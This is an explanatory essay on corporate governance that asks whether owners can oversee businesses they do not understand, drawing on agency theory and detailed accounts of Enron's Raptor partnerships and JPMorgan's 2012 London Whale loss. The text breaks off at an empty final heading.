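# Whether shareholders can oversee companies they do not understand

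## What overseeing a company asks of its owners

Shareholders own a company but, if it is large, usually take no part in running it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives who decide what the company makes, buys and borrows. Overseeing the company means watching these people and stepping in when they do badly. Some owners do this themselves, but most leave it to a monitor, such as a director, an auditor, an analyst, a regulator, or the staff who vote the shares that a fund holds. Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about how much of a business owners or monitors must understand to judge the people who run it. Some businesses now hand management decisions to AI agents, software that decides and acts towards a goal without routine human supervision, which raises a newer version of the question.

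### Ownership without control

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931) distinguished three ideas that people had treated as one. Ownership, he wrote, is having interests in an enterprise, control is having powers over it, and management is acting in it. When a child inherits a factory, the child has the interests and a guardian has the powers. Means argued that in the modern corporation, too, interests and powers had come to belong to different people.

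Means held that, for practical purposes, control lay with whoever could actually choose all or most of the board. That could take little money. The Van Sweringen brothers built a pyramid of holding companies, each with a controlling stake in the one below, and by 1930 an investment of under $20 million gave them command of eight major railroads with more than $2 billion in assets. The last type of control on Means's list was management control, which rests on no legal majority. He and the lawyer Adolf Berle expanded the argument into a book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Cheffins's *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* recounts that the two became so closely linked with the pattern that later writers named the large American public firm after them.

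The law gives shareholders only a few powers. They can vote on who sits on the board, on fundamental changes such as a merger or a new corporate charter, and on decisions where directors have a conflict of interest (Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). They can also sue when they believe that directors or a controlling owner have wronged them, or sell their shares. According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, Berle and Means thought selling was stockholders' only real power, and that even this was a weak restraint on managers.

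A passive owner has even fewer means of oversight. Such a person holds a company because it appears in an index, a published list such as the S&P 500 of large American companies, and a fund has promised to hold everything on the list. Nobody judged the company before buying it, and the fund will not sell it for being badly run. The owner's remaining means of oversight is the vote, and a few fund managers cast a great many votes. *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter, 2025), an openly polemical article, reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together make up the largest shareholder in almost all S&P 500 companies. It adds that institutions outsource voting decisions to advisory firms, which have no direct stake in the companies.

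### Owners who will not study and owners who cannot

A hypothetical company runs three ferries between a port and two islands. It has a million shares, several thousand shareholders and a manager who has worked on boats all her life. One shareholder owns a thousand shares, or 0.1% of the company. By spending £2,000 worth of his time on the accounts and fuel bills, he could discover that the company overpays for fuel by £100,000 a year. Fixing this would save the shareholders together fifty times the value of his time in the first year, but his part of the saving would be only £100, so he would be foolish to do the study alone.

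Economists call it free-riding when people wait for somebody else to make the effort. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall*, an article on Berle and Means's legacy, describes scattered shareholders as "rationally apathetic" because their stakes are too small to justify watching the firm or even voting. Those who do vote usually approve what the company recommends. Someone who holds a whole index has even less reason to study each company. Ten thousand pounds in a fund of 500 companies comes to £20 a company on average, and studying each one for an hour would take a quarter of a working year. The fund manager has a similar problem, because fees leave little to spend on any one company and rival funds with the same shares would get much of the benefit of any study.

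Still, the ferry shareholder could understand a fuel bill if he tried. Now suppose the manager replaces the printed fares with a system that resets every ticket price each hour, using a statistical model fitted to ten years of bookings, weather and school holidays. Profits rise. Laziness and thrift no longer explain the shareholder's trouble, because he reads the manual and asks sensible questions but still cannot tell whether the profits will last or whether the new fares will slowly drive the islanders away.

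People often confuse owners who do not bother to study a company with owners who cannot understand it, because both sign whatever the manager puts in front of them. Owners who do not bother can be helped by information that is easier to get, a larger stake, or a hired monitor who studies the company once for all of them. None of these helps if the monitor cannot understand the business either. The line between the two groups does shift, since anybody can learn some statistics given enough years. A fair test of whether a company is beyond its owners' understanding is whether any sum they could sensibly spend would buy them an explanation they could follow.

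### Comprehension and three ways of watching

Understanding a company means being able to explain why its strategy should work and what the figures in its accounts represent. The ferry company's accounts value its boats at £9 million. That is what the boats cost, less an allowance for wear based on a guess that a hull lasts thirty years. Someone who understands the figure knows this, and knows that no buyer has offered that amount.

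Oversight by results means judging the manager by outcomes such as profit, dividends or the share price, without following how she reached them. It requires the least knowledge from owners. But a shipping company's poor results may come from a stormy winter rather than a bad manager, and a manager can make this year's profit look better by putting off hull repairs.

Oversight by process means examining the manager's decisions and her reasons. The ferry board asks why she wants a fourth boat, reads the passenger forecast and questions it. This depends mostly on understanding the business. A board that lacks that understanding can only check that the meeting took place and that somebody wrote a forecast.

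Oversight by constraint limits what the manager may do and leaves her free within those limits. The charter might forbid the company to borrow more than half the value of its boats, or to enter any business but ferries. A shareholder who could not understand the forecast can still check whether the debt exceeds the limit. But whoever wrote the rule had to know which dangers mattered, and this borrowing limit is only as reliable as the £9 million valuation of the boats.

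### Which signals are worth paying by

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives a formal theory of oversight by results. An owner hires someone and cannot see how hard that person works, only the revenue, which also depends on luck. Economists call the resulting temptation to slack moral hazard. A fixed salary gives the employee no reason to work hard, but pay tied to revenue makes her bear risks she dislikes and cannot control. The best contract is a compromise, and Holmstrom proved that, under his assumptions, it always falls short of what the pair could achieve if the owner could see the work.

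Holmstrom illustrated this with a repairman whose care determines how long a machine runs before it breaks. In his example, a repairman whose effort the owner can see works at a level of 1 for flat pay of 1/4. When the owner sees only the machine's earnings, x, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)², effort drops to 1/2, and Holmstrom's measure of joint welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16. The owner can recover some of this loss with extra information. If the machine can also fail because of a component outside the repairman's control, and the owner can find out which part broke, he can induce the same effort more cheaply by paying the repairman more when that component was at fault.

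The general theorem settles when such a signal, y, deserves a place in the contract beside the outcome x. Write f(x, y; a) for the probability of seeing x and y together when the employee takes action a. The signal is worthless if and only if this splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

with the action in the second factor alone. In words: once the owner knows x, learning y would not change his estimate of what the employee did. Any other signal has some value, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing. For the ferries, the takings of a rival line across the bay would qualify. If both lines lose money in the same January, the shareholders should blame the weather, and they can work that out without knowing how to steer a boat.

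Holmstrom pointed out that an owner may save further by looking closely only after a bad result, or by checking at random. If a check shows exactly what the employee did and the owner can impose heavy penalties, even a tiny chance of a check is enough to make the employee act as the owner wants.

The theorem does not settle how much a signal is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, explain that economists struggle to weigh the gain from a more precise signal against its cost because they typically cannot solve for the best contract. Companies do not follow the theory closely either. For example, they often fail to adjust chief executives' bonuses for how other firms in the industry did, according to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*. In his 2016 prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom described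 a shift beyond pay, towards models in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

The 1979 paper assumes that the owner and the manager agree on the probabilities, so the owner knows what the takings would tend to look like if the manager worked hard and if she did not. That is reasonable for a company with three ferries and decades of records. In a business that nobody has tried before, an owner might need to understand a good deal before he could tell what the numbers showed about the manager's effort.

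### Who decides when the manager knows more

Aghion and Tirole study what happens when the person with the power to act knows too little. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate, but does so only when she has learned enough to prefer something else. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because choosing for herself in ignorance could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Aghion and Tirole's first examples include shareholders with limited control over a board that its own executives may dominate.

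Let B be the profit from the boss's favourite project, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. She learns the facts with probability E, and he learns them with probability e. Before she counts the cost of her own study, she expects

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

If, to use invented numbers for the ferry board and its manager, B is £100,000, α is 0.6 and e is 0.7, a board that learns the facts one time in five expects £53,600, and a board that never learns them expects £42,000. The gap may be smaller, because a manager who expects no interference tries harder to find good projects. If her e rises to 0.9, the board that never learns the facts expects £54,000, slightly more than the board that sometimes does. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss does best to take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, since an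 overloaded boss can credibly promise not to meddle.

In a model with n equal partners, each receives one nth of the gain from learning the facts but does all the work of his own study. Under ordinary assumptions about how the burden of study grows with effort, the partners together watch less than a single owner would. If that burden grows very steeply, many people who each look a little can do better than one who looks hard.

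Owners who could never understand the company have an E of zero, so how well they do depends only on e and α. They can pay the manager out of profits, so that the project she prefers is more often the one they prefer. They can also enforce rules that restrict what she may do, a form of oversight that Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote as a way to raise α. Or they can let her act first and reserve the right to stop her at a cost, as shareholders do in a takeover or a contested vote to replace the board. This last option still requires someone to notice that a project has gone badly wrong.

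### What an index holder borrows

The share price is the one source of knowledge that passive owners do not gather themselves. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz worked out how far these owners can rely on it. In their model, the return on a share is u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who find that θ is high buy the share and push its price up, so people who see only the price can infer something about θ.

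They cannot infer all of it. If the price gave θ away completely, nobody would pay c to learn what everyone could read for nothing. But if nobody paid, the price would carry no information, and it would be worth somebody's while to pay. The market settles only where random changes in the supply of shares blur the price enough to reward the people who study. In their worked example,

1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1)/n,

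where ρ² measures how closely the price follows θ, a is the traders' dislike of risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Dearer study makes prices less informative. More noise, surprisingly, does not, because it draws in more informed traders until the price is as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove all this only for one convenient type of risk aversion and for normally distributed returns, and they offered the wider claims as conjectures.

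Suppose an investor counts a ferry company's passengers through February, finds more than the market expects, and buys shares. An index fund that buys the next morning pays a price that reflects part of the count, so it benefits from the investor's work. Informed traders profit by buying cheaply from people who know less, but a fund that seldom trades loses little this way. The price also gives the fund limited information. A falling price is a sign that better-informed people expect less of the company, but it does not show whether the fault lies with the fares, the fuel contract or the manager. An index fund cannot respond by selling, so it needs to know the cause before it can vote sensibly.

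### Whether the owners must understand

One school holds that owners must understand a company to oversee it, because a figure is evidence only to someone who knows how it came about. Managers prepare the accounts and know which lines the owners read. If the manager of a ferry company postpones hull repairs, she improves every number her shareholders see, and shareholders who don't know how hulls age will reward her for it. Someone has to choose which measures to watch, notice when one is no longer informative, and set limits on managers that address the actual risks. Owners who can do none of this keep their votes but give up what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

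The rival school holds that oversight requires only reliable signals and the power to act on them. Patients who cannot follow an operation can still check a surgeon's survival record and licence, and go elsewhere if they are not satisfied. Similarly, the ferry shareholders could oversee the manager with a passenger count by someone she did not hire, a surveyor's report on the hulls, a statement direct from the bank, and enough votes to dismiss her. They would not need anyone to explain the fare model. Defenders of this view can add that apparent understanding can also mislead, since a director who explains the strategy fluently may only have learned the manager's explanation of it.

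Someone must still understand what is being checked, but the surveyor needs to understand only hulls, and the bank needs to know only the balance. The two schools disagree about whether a few such narrow checks add up to a judgement of the whole company, especially when each part is sound and the danger lies in how the parts fit together.

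## Enron: accounts that were published but not understood

Enron, a Houston energy company, grew fast in the 1990s by buying pipelines and power plants and then building trading businesses around them. On 16 October 2001 it announced an after-tax loss of $544 million on deals with a partnership that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed. It also cut its stated shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy within seven weeks. Its published accounts had included descriptions of the deals for more than a year, but few shareholders or analysts had understood them.

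*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) gives the fullest account of the deals. Shortly before the bankruptcy, Enron's board set up the committee that wrote it. The committee's lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people, but they could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow declined to answer most of their questions. Winokur had been an Enron director throughout, so the passages that judge the board give only the views of Powers and Troubh.

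### How Enron insured itself with its own shares

Enron owned large stakes in other companies, many of them young, and it marked these stakes to market. This means it restated their value every quarter at what they would sell for at the time, and counted a rise as profit and a fall as loss, even though it had sold nothing. The ferry company, by contrast, values its boats at what they cost, less wear. Energy traders treated long contracts in a similar way to Enron's stakes. A trader who expected to earn $2 million a year for ten years could book much of the $20 million on signing, before the customer had paid anything. Where no market price existed, managers estimated one.

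Marking to market made Enron's results look better while its investments rose in value, but any later fall would also have to appear in the accounts. Enron wanted to hedge, which means paying someone else to bear the loss, but many of its stakes were too big and too hard to sell for it to hedge them with outsiders in the usual way.

Enron used special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships created for one narrow job, such as owning a building and leasing it out. Under the American accounting rules of the time, the company that set up such an entity, called its sponsor, could treat it as an outsider if an independent owner controlled it, invested at least 3% of the value of its assets and kept that money at risk. The sponsor could then keep the entity's debts off its own balance sheet and record profits on dealings with it.

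This simplified version of the scheme uses invented numbers. Enron owns shares in an internet company, which it values at $100 million. It creates an entity and gives it $97 million of Enron's own shares in return for a promise to pay later. An outside partnership adds $3 million, which just satisfies the 3% rule. The entity agrees to pay Enron for any fall in the value of the internet shares and will receive any gain. Before this contract starts, Enron pays the entity a $4 million fee, which the entity passes to the partnership. The partnership has now recovered its money and made $1 million, yet on paper it still has $3 million at stake.

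The internet shares then fall to $40 million. Enron records a $60 million loss, but also a $60 million gain because the entity owes it that sum, so its reported profit does not change. But the entity can pay only with the partnership's $3 million and the shares that Enron gave it, so Enron's owners bear nearly all the loss. If Enron's own shares also halve, the entity has only $51.5 million to pay its $60 million debt, and Enron must report the $8.5 million shortfall as a loss.

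Enron used entities called the Raptors to insure its investments. In April 2000 LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed, put $30 million into the first of them. Enron contributed its own shares, and rights to shares, worth about $537 million. It also paid the entity $41 million for options, and LJM2 collected the same amount before the entity insured any of Enron's investments. Raptor III was even more fragile, because its main asset was shares in New Power, an Enron offshoot, and it was meant to insure Enron against a fall in the price of those same shares.

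Over five quarters the Raptors kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's income statement. Powers and colleagues calculated that Enron's pre-tax earnings for the period would have been $429 million without the Raptors, instead of the $1.5 billion it reported. When Enron's shares fell in early 2001 and two Raptors could no longer cover their debts to Enron, managers supported them with further contracts for Enron shares, apparently without telling the board. That quarter Enron reported a loss of $36.6 million on the Raptors' debts instead of $504 million.

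An older deal failed the 3% rule outright. In 1997 Enron needed a new partner for an investment fund it ran jointly with California's public pension fund, or it would have to put the investment fund's debt on its own balance sheet. It helped Michael Kopper, one of Fastow's staff, form Chewco to be that partner. Enron found no independent investor for Chewco and financed it almost entirely with debt. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and for LJM1, a Fastow partnership. The correction added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and cut its reported 1999 profit of $893 million by $248 million.

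### What Enron published and what it left out

Enron's public filings mentioned the partnerships, the Raptors and the deals between them, so Powers and colleagues thought the press was generally wrong to call the partnerships secret. The details missing from these disclosures mattered more than anything Enron concealed entirely.

| Subject | What Enron published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
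| Fastow's role | His name, as the person managing both partnerships, in the May 2000 statement to shareholders | How much he earned from them |
| Options on Enron's shares | A payment of $123 million for options on 21.7 million shares | That the options paid out only if Enron's shares fell |
| Sales to the partnerships | The number of sales and their total value | That Enron bought some of the assets back, sometimes within months |
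| The Raptors | What each side put in, and $500 million of revenue from them in 2000 | That LJM2 took out $82 million that year before two of them insured anything |

Enron also told shareholders that the terms of the deals were similar to those it could have got from unrelated parties, though it kept changing the wording. Accounting rules allowed that statement only if the company could support it, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tried. Someone had written "need positive evidence" on a draft. Even after months with Enron's internal records, Powers and colleagues could not tell which deals some of the notes described.

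### Oversimplify or overwhelm

American securities law relies on companies to publish the facts and on investors to look after themselves. Schwarcz (2004), a law professor who had also worked as counsel on complex deals, argued in *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity* that this cannot work for some of them. A short description leaves out what an investor needs to judge the risk, and most investors, including many professionals, cannot understand a full one. The Powers report on Enron runs to more than 200 pages, though it covers only the most significant deals and its writers had hindsight and expert lawyers.

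Ordinary deals are not much easier to understand. Schwarcz's assistant reviewed twenty disclosure documents for structured transactions and found that the description of the deal alone averaged forty single-spaced pages. In another check, eight of eighteen companies had more than fifty public deals each. At forty pages per deal, a shareholder in one of the eight would have more than 2,000 pages to read. Schwarcz considered requiring companies to publish both a short version and a full one, but thought this would be expensive, would not help people who could not follow the full version, and would not work where the details were trade secrets.

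He argued that people could decipher such deals because people had built them, though it might take a team. (Another law professor, Henry Hu, later argued, by contrast, that some banks cannot be adequately described.) But somebody must pay for that team of experts. Schwarcz (2008) pointed out in *Disclosure's Failure in the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* that a fund manager knows exactly what experts cost but can only guess what their understanding is worth. He also cited research by Paul Healy and Krishna Palepu on managers' incentives. A manager who thinks a share is overpriced but follows the crowd escapes blame when it crashes, because the other managers made the same mistake.

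Schwarcz considered three responses. Regulators could tolerate poor disclosure and trust market prices to reflect the truth, but he doubted that prices could do so when few traders understood the deals. They could ban complex deals, but most of them transfer risk and let companies borrow more cheaply. He preferred a rule barring managers from having a material conflict of interest in any deal too complex for disclosure to explain. Shareholders could then rely on the managers' judgement without understanding the deal, and would need to know only who was on each side of it.

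Such a rule would have stopped the chief financial officer from managing LJM2, which Powers and Troubh agreed the board should never have allowed. But the rule might not have stopped the Raptors, because Enron's managers would still have wanted to hide losses, and a partnership with no ties to them might have accepted $41 million for the same service. Schwarcz himself noted in 2008 that the remedy does not protect people who buy securities from the special-purpose entity, because the sponsor's managers owe them no duty.

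Enron is also an awkward example of the dilemma, because much of what it left out was simple to state. When the board's finance committee considered Raptor I, the company secretary wrote on the presentation: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." That line gives the purpose of a Raptor, though explaining how one worked takes many pages. Schwarcz thought complexity explained Enron's poor notes better than intentional fraud did. But Powers and colleagues found an effort to hide Fastow's gains and play down the deals, and most of the missing facts in the table could each be stated in a sentence. The law professor Ronald Gilson held that companies with complicated financing should explain it completely, in plain English, and for Enron, at least, plain English would have helped a great deal.

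### The people who doubted

Some outsiders grew suspicious early. In 2000 the reporter Jonathan Weil wrote in a Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* about how Enron and other large energy traders booked their profits. James Chanos, who ran the investment firm Kynikos Associates, heard about the article from a friend that October, according to his 2003 testimony, reprinted in *Chanos on Hedge Funds and Short Selling* (2011). Kynikos sold shares short, which means it borrowed shares, sold them, and gained if it could buy them back for less. Chanos, unlike most of Enron's owners, therefore had a reason to look for bad news.

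By Chanos's account in *Anyone Could Have Seen Enron Coming* (2013), one warning was Enron's refusal to recognise what he considered certain losses in California. One of his analysts remarked that Enron never seemed able to admit to a losing trade. In February 2001 Chanos presented the case at his firm's annual conference, where most attendees found the numbers very troubling. Afterwards, total short sales of Enron stock began to rise.

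According to the Texas Observer (2002), analysts at the research firm John S. Herold estimated that the profit margin on Enron's trading had fallen from 6.5% in 1995 to 2.7% in 2000, and they valued the shares at no more than $53.20. They still called Enron a "premier energy trader".

These cases show that outsiders could come to doubt Enron from public information, but they are weaker evidence that any outsider understood its structures. Herold's analysts knew the trading business well enough to measure its margin, yet they valued the shares at $53.20 each before the bankruptcy made them almost worthless. Chanos told his story after the collapse, and short sellers who had doubted sound companies that year had no reason to tell theirs. Chanos may also have been unusually able. His friend Tobias (2002) wrote in *The Pro Who Shorted Enron* that few fund managers or Wall Street analysts could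 match his homework and critical thinking.

Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, is a better test because she put her doubts in writing before the collapse. In August 2001 she wrote to Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Powers and colleagues judged her right on several important points. On others she had identified a real problem but had the facts wrong. She had eight years' experience at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and access that no shareholder had, but she could raise the alarm without getting every detail right. Lay passed her letter to Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on the deals. The firm agreed not to question Andersen's accounting and concluded that no wider investigation was needed.

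So people can become suspicious of accounts without fully understanding them, though those who suspected Enron were far from ignorant. Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor whom Schwarcz cites, criticized most investors who could not follow the notes for failing to treat their own confusion as information. A shareholder who has read a note three times and still cannot say what the deal was for has good reason to ask about it or to own fewer shares.

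### Signals that need little accounting

The easiest warning sign to spot was that an Enron officer stood on both sides of the deals. From May 2000 a shareholder could learn this from one passage without understanding how options work. Such a conflict of interest does not prove wrongdoing by itself, since a family firm may rent its office from its founder on fair terms, but shareholders can use it to decide what to ask about. Managers can also hide it. In 2001 Enron reported that the officer had sold his interest and that the partnerships were no longer related to Enron, but did not mention that the buyer was Kopper, who had recently left the company.

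A more revealing question would have been how much Fastow earned from the partnerships. The rules required Enron to publish the amount "where practicable", and its lawyers reasoned that this was not practicable while many of the deals remained open. Shareholders could therefore see that the figure was missing, but could not obtain it. The board's finance committee called for a review of this pay in October 2000, but apparently nobody carried it out. Directors and senior managers did not ask Fastow for the figure until October 2001, after press reports. He had received at least $30 million. In one case a $25,000 stake had returned $4.5 million in about two months. Someone who knew nothing of accounting could have seen from this that Enron was giving money away.

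A common test compares profit with cash, because managers have more discretion over how they estimate profit. A crude version of the test would have cleared Enron, even though the Raptors' $500 million of revenue in 2000 brought in no outside money. Enron's annual report for that year showed about $4.8 billion of cash from operations against net income of $979 million, but investigators later found that loans disguised as commodity trades had inflated the cash figure. The note on the Raptors gave a better clue, because it showed that their revenue was about half the size of the year's net income.

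An owner could not tell from any of these signals what Enron was worth. A short seller could act on the doubt they raised, but an index fund had to keep its shares. The fund could still vote against the directors who had let Enron's finance chief do business with the company, and it did not need to value a Raptor to do so.

A list of warning signs drawn up after a collapse also cannot show how often sound companies display the same signs. A shareholder who sold shares in every company that had related-party transactions, or a note to the accounts he could not follow, might avoid the next Enron but might also avoid many healthy companies.

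### What fraud adds to complexity

Schwarcz compared deliberate complexity to three-card monte, a street game in which the dealer moves the cards to confuse the player. He compared honest complexity to quantum mechanics, which is hard because of its subject. Enron's deals contained some of both, and the company also committed fraud by reporting false information.

In September 2000, when shares in the technology company Avici Systems traded at about $95.50, Enron and LJM2 agreed that a Raptor would insure Enron's Avici shares. They backdated the contract to 3 August, when the shares were at their all-time high of $162.50, which let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses. The first Raptor's documents and the presentations to the board also left out the understanding that LJM2 would get its money out before any hedging began. Someone who understood every published page and the contracts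 would still have been wrong about when the Avici deal was made and when LJM2 would get its money. The Department of Justice drew on the Powers report in its criminal case against Fastow, who pleaded guilty in 2004.

Complexity does not excuse the people who understood. Powers and colleagues had no doubt that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand every critical feature of the Raptors. Andersen had helped to design them, and billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the partnership and Chewco deals on top of its audit fees. Enron's shareholders were paying an auditor that had the necessary knowledge but also earned money from the deals it was meant to judge.

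False facts and honest complexity also need different remedies. Owners can fight false facts by punishing lies and by using evidence that managers do not control, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance or a trading record that shows the date of a contract. These remedies do little against honest complexity, where every date and balance may be correct and the managers themselves have misjudged the risk. Most of the signals at Enron worked because somebody had something to hide. Honest managers who misunderstand their own business may have no conflict of interest or secret pay, and if a shareholder asks whether the company is safe, they will sincerely say yes.

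## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and whether outsiders can judge a bank

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by a small team in its London office. The press called the trader behind them the "London Whale" because his orders were big enough to move market prices. Some of the staff hid losses, as Enron's managers had. But the bank's investigators concluded that neither the traders nor their managers had fully understood the strategy, so the bank could not have properly explained its risks to shareholders even if everyone had been honest.

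The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Its staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and messages. The calls were on tape because British rules require firms to record calls about trading. Four former London employees central to the events refused interviews, so the staff worked out their reasoning from what they had said and written at the time.

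### A hedge that grew into a bet

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. In 2006 it began trading credit derivatives, which work like insurance on a borrower's debts. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if the borrower defaults. The contracts change in value whenever traders revise their view of the borrower, so either side can gain or lose a lot before any default. Traders measure a position by its notional amount, roughly the sum insured.

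The bank described the portfolio as a hedge, insurance that would pay out if companies began to fail and the bank's loans lost money. But it could not show the subcommittee any document from the first five years that set out which assets the portfolio protected, or how well. An examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, called it a "make believe voodoo magic 'composite hedge'" in an internal email.

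In 2011 the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. That December the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier holdings more heavily and determines how much capital a bank must have. Banks usually do this by selling risky holdings, but the head trader, Bruno Iksil, estimated in January 2012 that shrinking the portfolio might cost $590 million. The traders instead sold large amounts of protection, hoping that the premiums and gains on the new contracts would offset losses on the old ones. By the end of March the portfolio's net notional amount was $157 billion.

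JPMorgan's portfolio began as insurance against a credit crisis, which would cause losses on the bank's loans. To cover the premiums, the bank sold similar insurance to others. By March 2012 it had sold so much that the portfolio would have lost money in a crisis, adding to the losses on the loans.

The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, according to the traders' figures, which understated the losses. The head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. The press identified the bank two weeks later. The reported loss for the year reached $2 billion in May and $4.4 billion at the end of June.

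### How the measured risk halved

Banks try to control traders by setting limits on measures of risk, so that senior managers do not have to follow every trade. The Chief Investment Office had five such measures. The best known is value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day of ordinary trading. JPMorgan calculated it at a 95% level, so a VaR of $67 million meant that the bank expected to lose more than $67 million on about one day in twenty, but VaR does not measure how much more.

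In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chairman and chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, agreed to raise the limit temporarily. Meanwhile the office had developed a new VaR model, because its analysts thought the old one overstated the risk. The bank approved the new model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, while the old one gave $132 million for the same positions.

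The bank would normally have run the two models side by side for several months. Its reviewers had found problems with the new one and asked for a plan to fix them, but nobody finished the work. Patrick Hagan, who designed the model, also had to operate it, typing trading data into spreadsheets every day. The model contained calculation errors that lowered its results. The bank kept the office's VaR limit at $95 million despite a recommendation to cut it to $70 million to suit the new model. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, within the limit, while the old one gave $192 million, about twice the limit.

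JPMorgan told the subcommittee that it had not changed the model to give the traders more room. But Dimon testified that the new model "allowed them to take more risk". Hagan was astonished when investigators showed him how far the reported figure had fallen.

A different measure, designed for a very bad year rather than an ordinary day, was a clearer warning. In late February it estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion. One of the office's risk managers wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The bank's leading model expert replied that the portfolio's $33 billion growth explained the increase in the estimate. The eventual loss was close to that figure, although one outcome cannot prove that a model of rare events is accurate.

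Between January and April the office breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. The bank's staff recorded the breaches and reported them to managers, who responded by raising the limit, disputing the measure or replacing the risk model. Limits are a weak form of oversight when the people subject to them, or their bosses, can change how compliance is measured.

### A loss that depended on who priced it

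The size of the loss was an estimate. For each contract, dealers quote a price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. The office had valued its contracts near the midpoint, but from late January it picked more favourable prices within the range. On a portfolio of $157 billion, a shift of a tenth of one per cent changes the value by $157 million. For five days in March, a junior trader kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the office's valuations and those at midpoint prices. By 16 March the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year. At midpoint prices, they would have been $593 million.

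In May the bank's controller reviewed the first quarter and concluded that the reported loss of $719 million was acceptable, though midpoint prices gave a loss of $1.2 billion. The bank changed its mind only after investigators had listened to recordings of the traders' calls. In July it added $660 million to the first-quarter loss because it had decided that the London staff had not valued the contracts in good faith.

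An easier clue was that JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same contracts as its chief investment office but valued them differently. The office's trading partners noticed the gap and disputed how much collateral (security against what is owed) JPMorgan should give them. These disputes peaked at $690 million. A director who could not price the contracts could still have asked why the bank valued them in two different ways.

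### What directors, regulators and investors heard

Information about the portfolio became less complete as it moved up the bank. Hogan told the subcommittee that he had not known how large the portfolio was before the press reports. Dimon grew dissatisfied with his daily reports and, on 30 April, demanded to see the positions themselves. According to a newspaper account repeated in Hu's *Financial Innovation and Governance Mechanisms* (2015), he "couldn't breathe" when he saw them.

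The directors were even further removed. In a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, JPMorgan admitted that people across the bank had kept information within separate groups. Hu notes that one of the gaps was between senior management and the board's committees. A committee of directors recommended that managers report more systematically to the board's Risk Policy Committee on how the bank approved its models and responded to serious breaches of limits (JPMorgan Chase, 2013). This suggests that the directors had not already been getting such reports consistently.

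Regulators apparently received more information than the directors did, but made little use of it. JPMorgan kept the portfolio out of its regular reports to the OCC for years, and in January 2012 told the agency it planned to shrink the portfolio. But it also sent the OCC routine notices of the limit breaches and the new VaR model, and the subcommittee found no sign that anyone at the OCC had asked about them. According to an inspector general's report quoted by beSpacific, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had recognised risks in the office's trading years earlier and planned examinations in 2008 and 2010, but did not discuss those risks with the OCC.

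On 13 April, Dimon told investors that the press reports were a "tempest in a teapot". The chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told them that the bank's firm-wide risk managers had overseen the positions, that regulators could see them fully, and that they protected the bank in a crisis. The Senate subcommittee judged each of these statements inaccurate. The bank also published a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office, only $3 million more than the quarter before, without mentioning that a new model had produced the figure. Anyone comparing the two quarters would have thought that little had changed, although the portfolio had tripled in that time.

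JPMorgan's share price did not react negatively to these reassurances. On 10 May the bank disclosed the $2 billion loss and a corrected VaR of $129 million, and within a week its shares fell from $40.74 to $33.93. With about 3.8 billion shares, the bank lost some $26 billion in market value, four times the final trading loss. Investors probably lowered their opinion of the bank's controls as well as its profits, though other bank shares were also falling that month. An index fund that relied on the share price in April was relying on what Braunstein and Dimon had told the investors whose trades set it.

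Shareholders learned much about the loss from a task force led by Michael Cavanagh, a senior executive whom the bank promoted during the investigation. Fortune (2013) reported criticism of the bank for not hiring an outside investigator, though a former SEC general counsel said he would have advised the same approach. The task force criticized the bank's managers, but only the Senate staff, who did not work for the bank, compared its public statements with what executives already knew.

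### Whether anyone can describe a large bank

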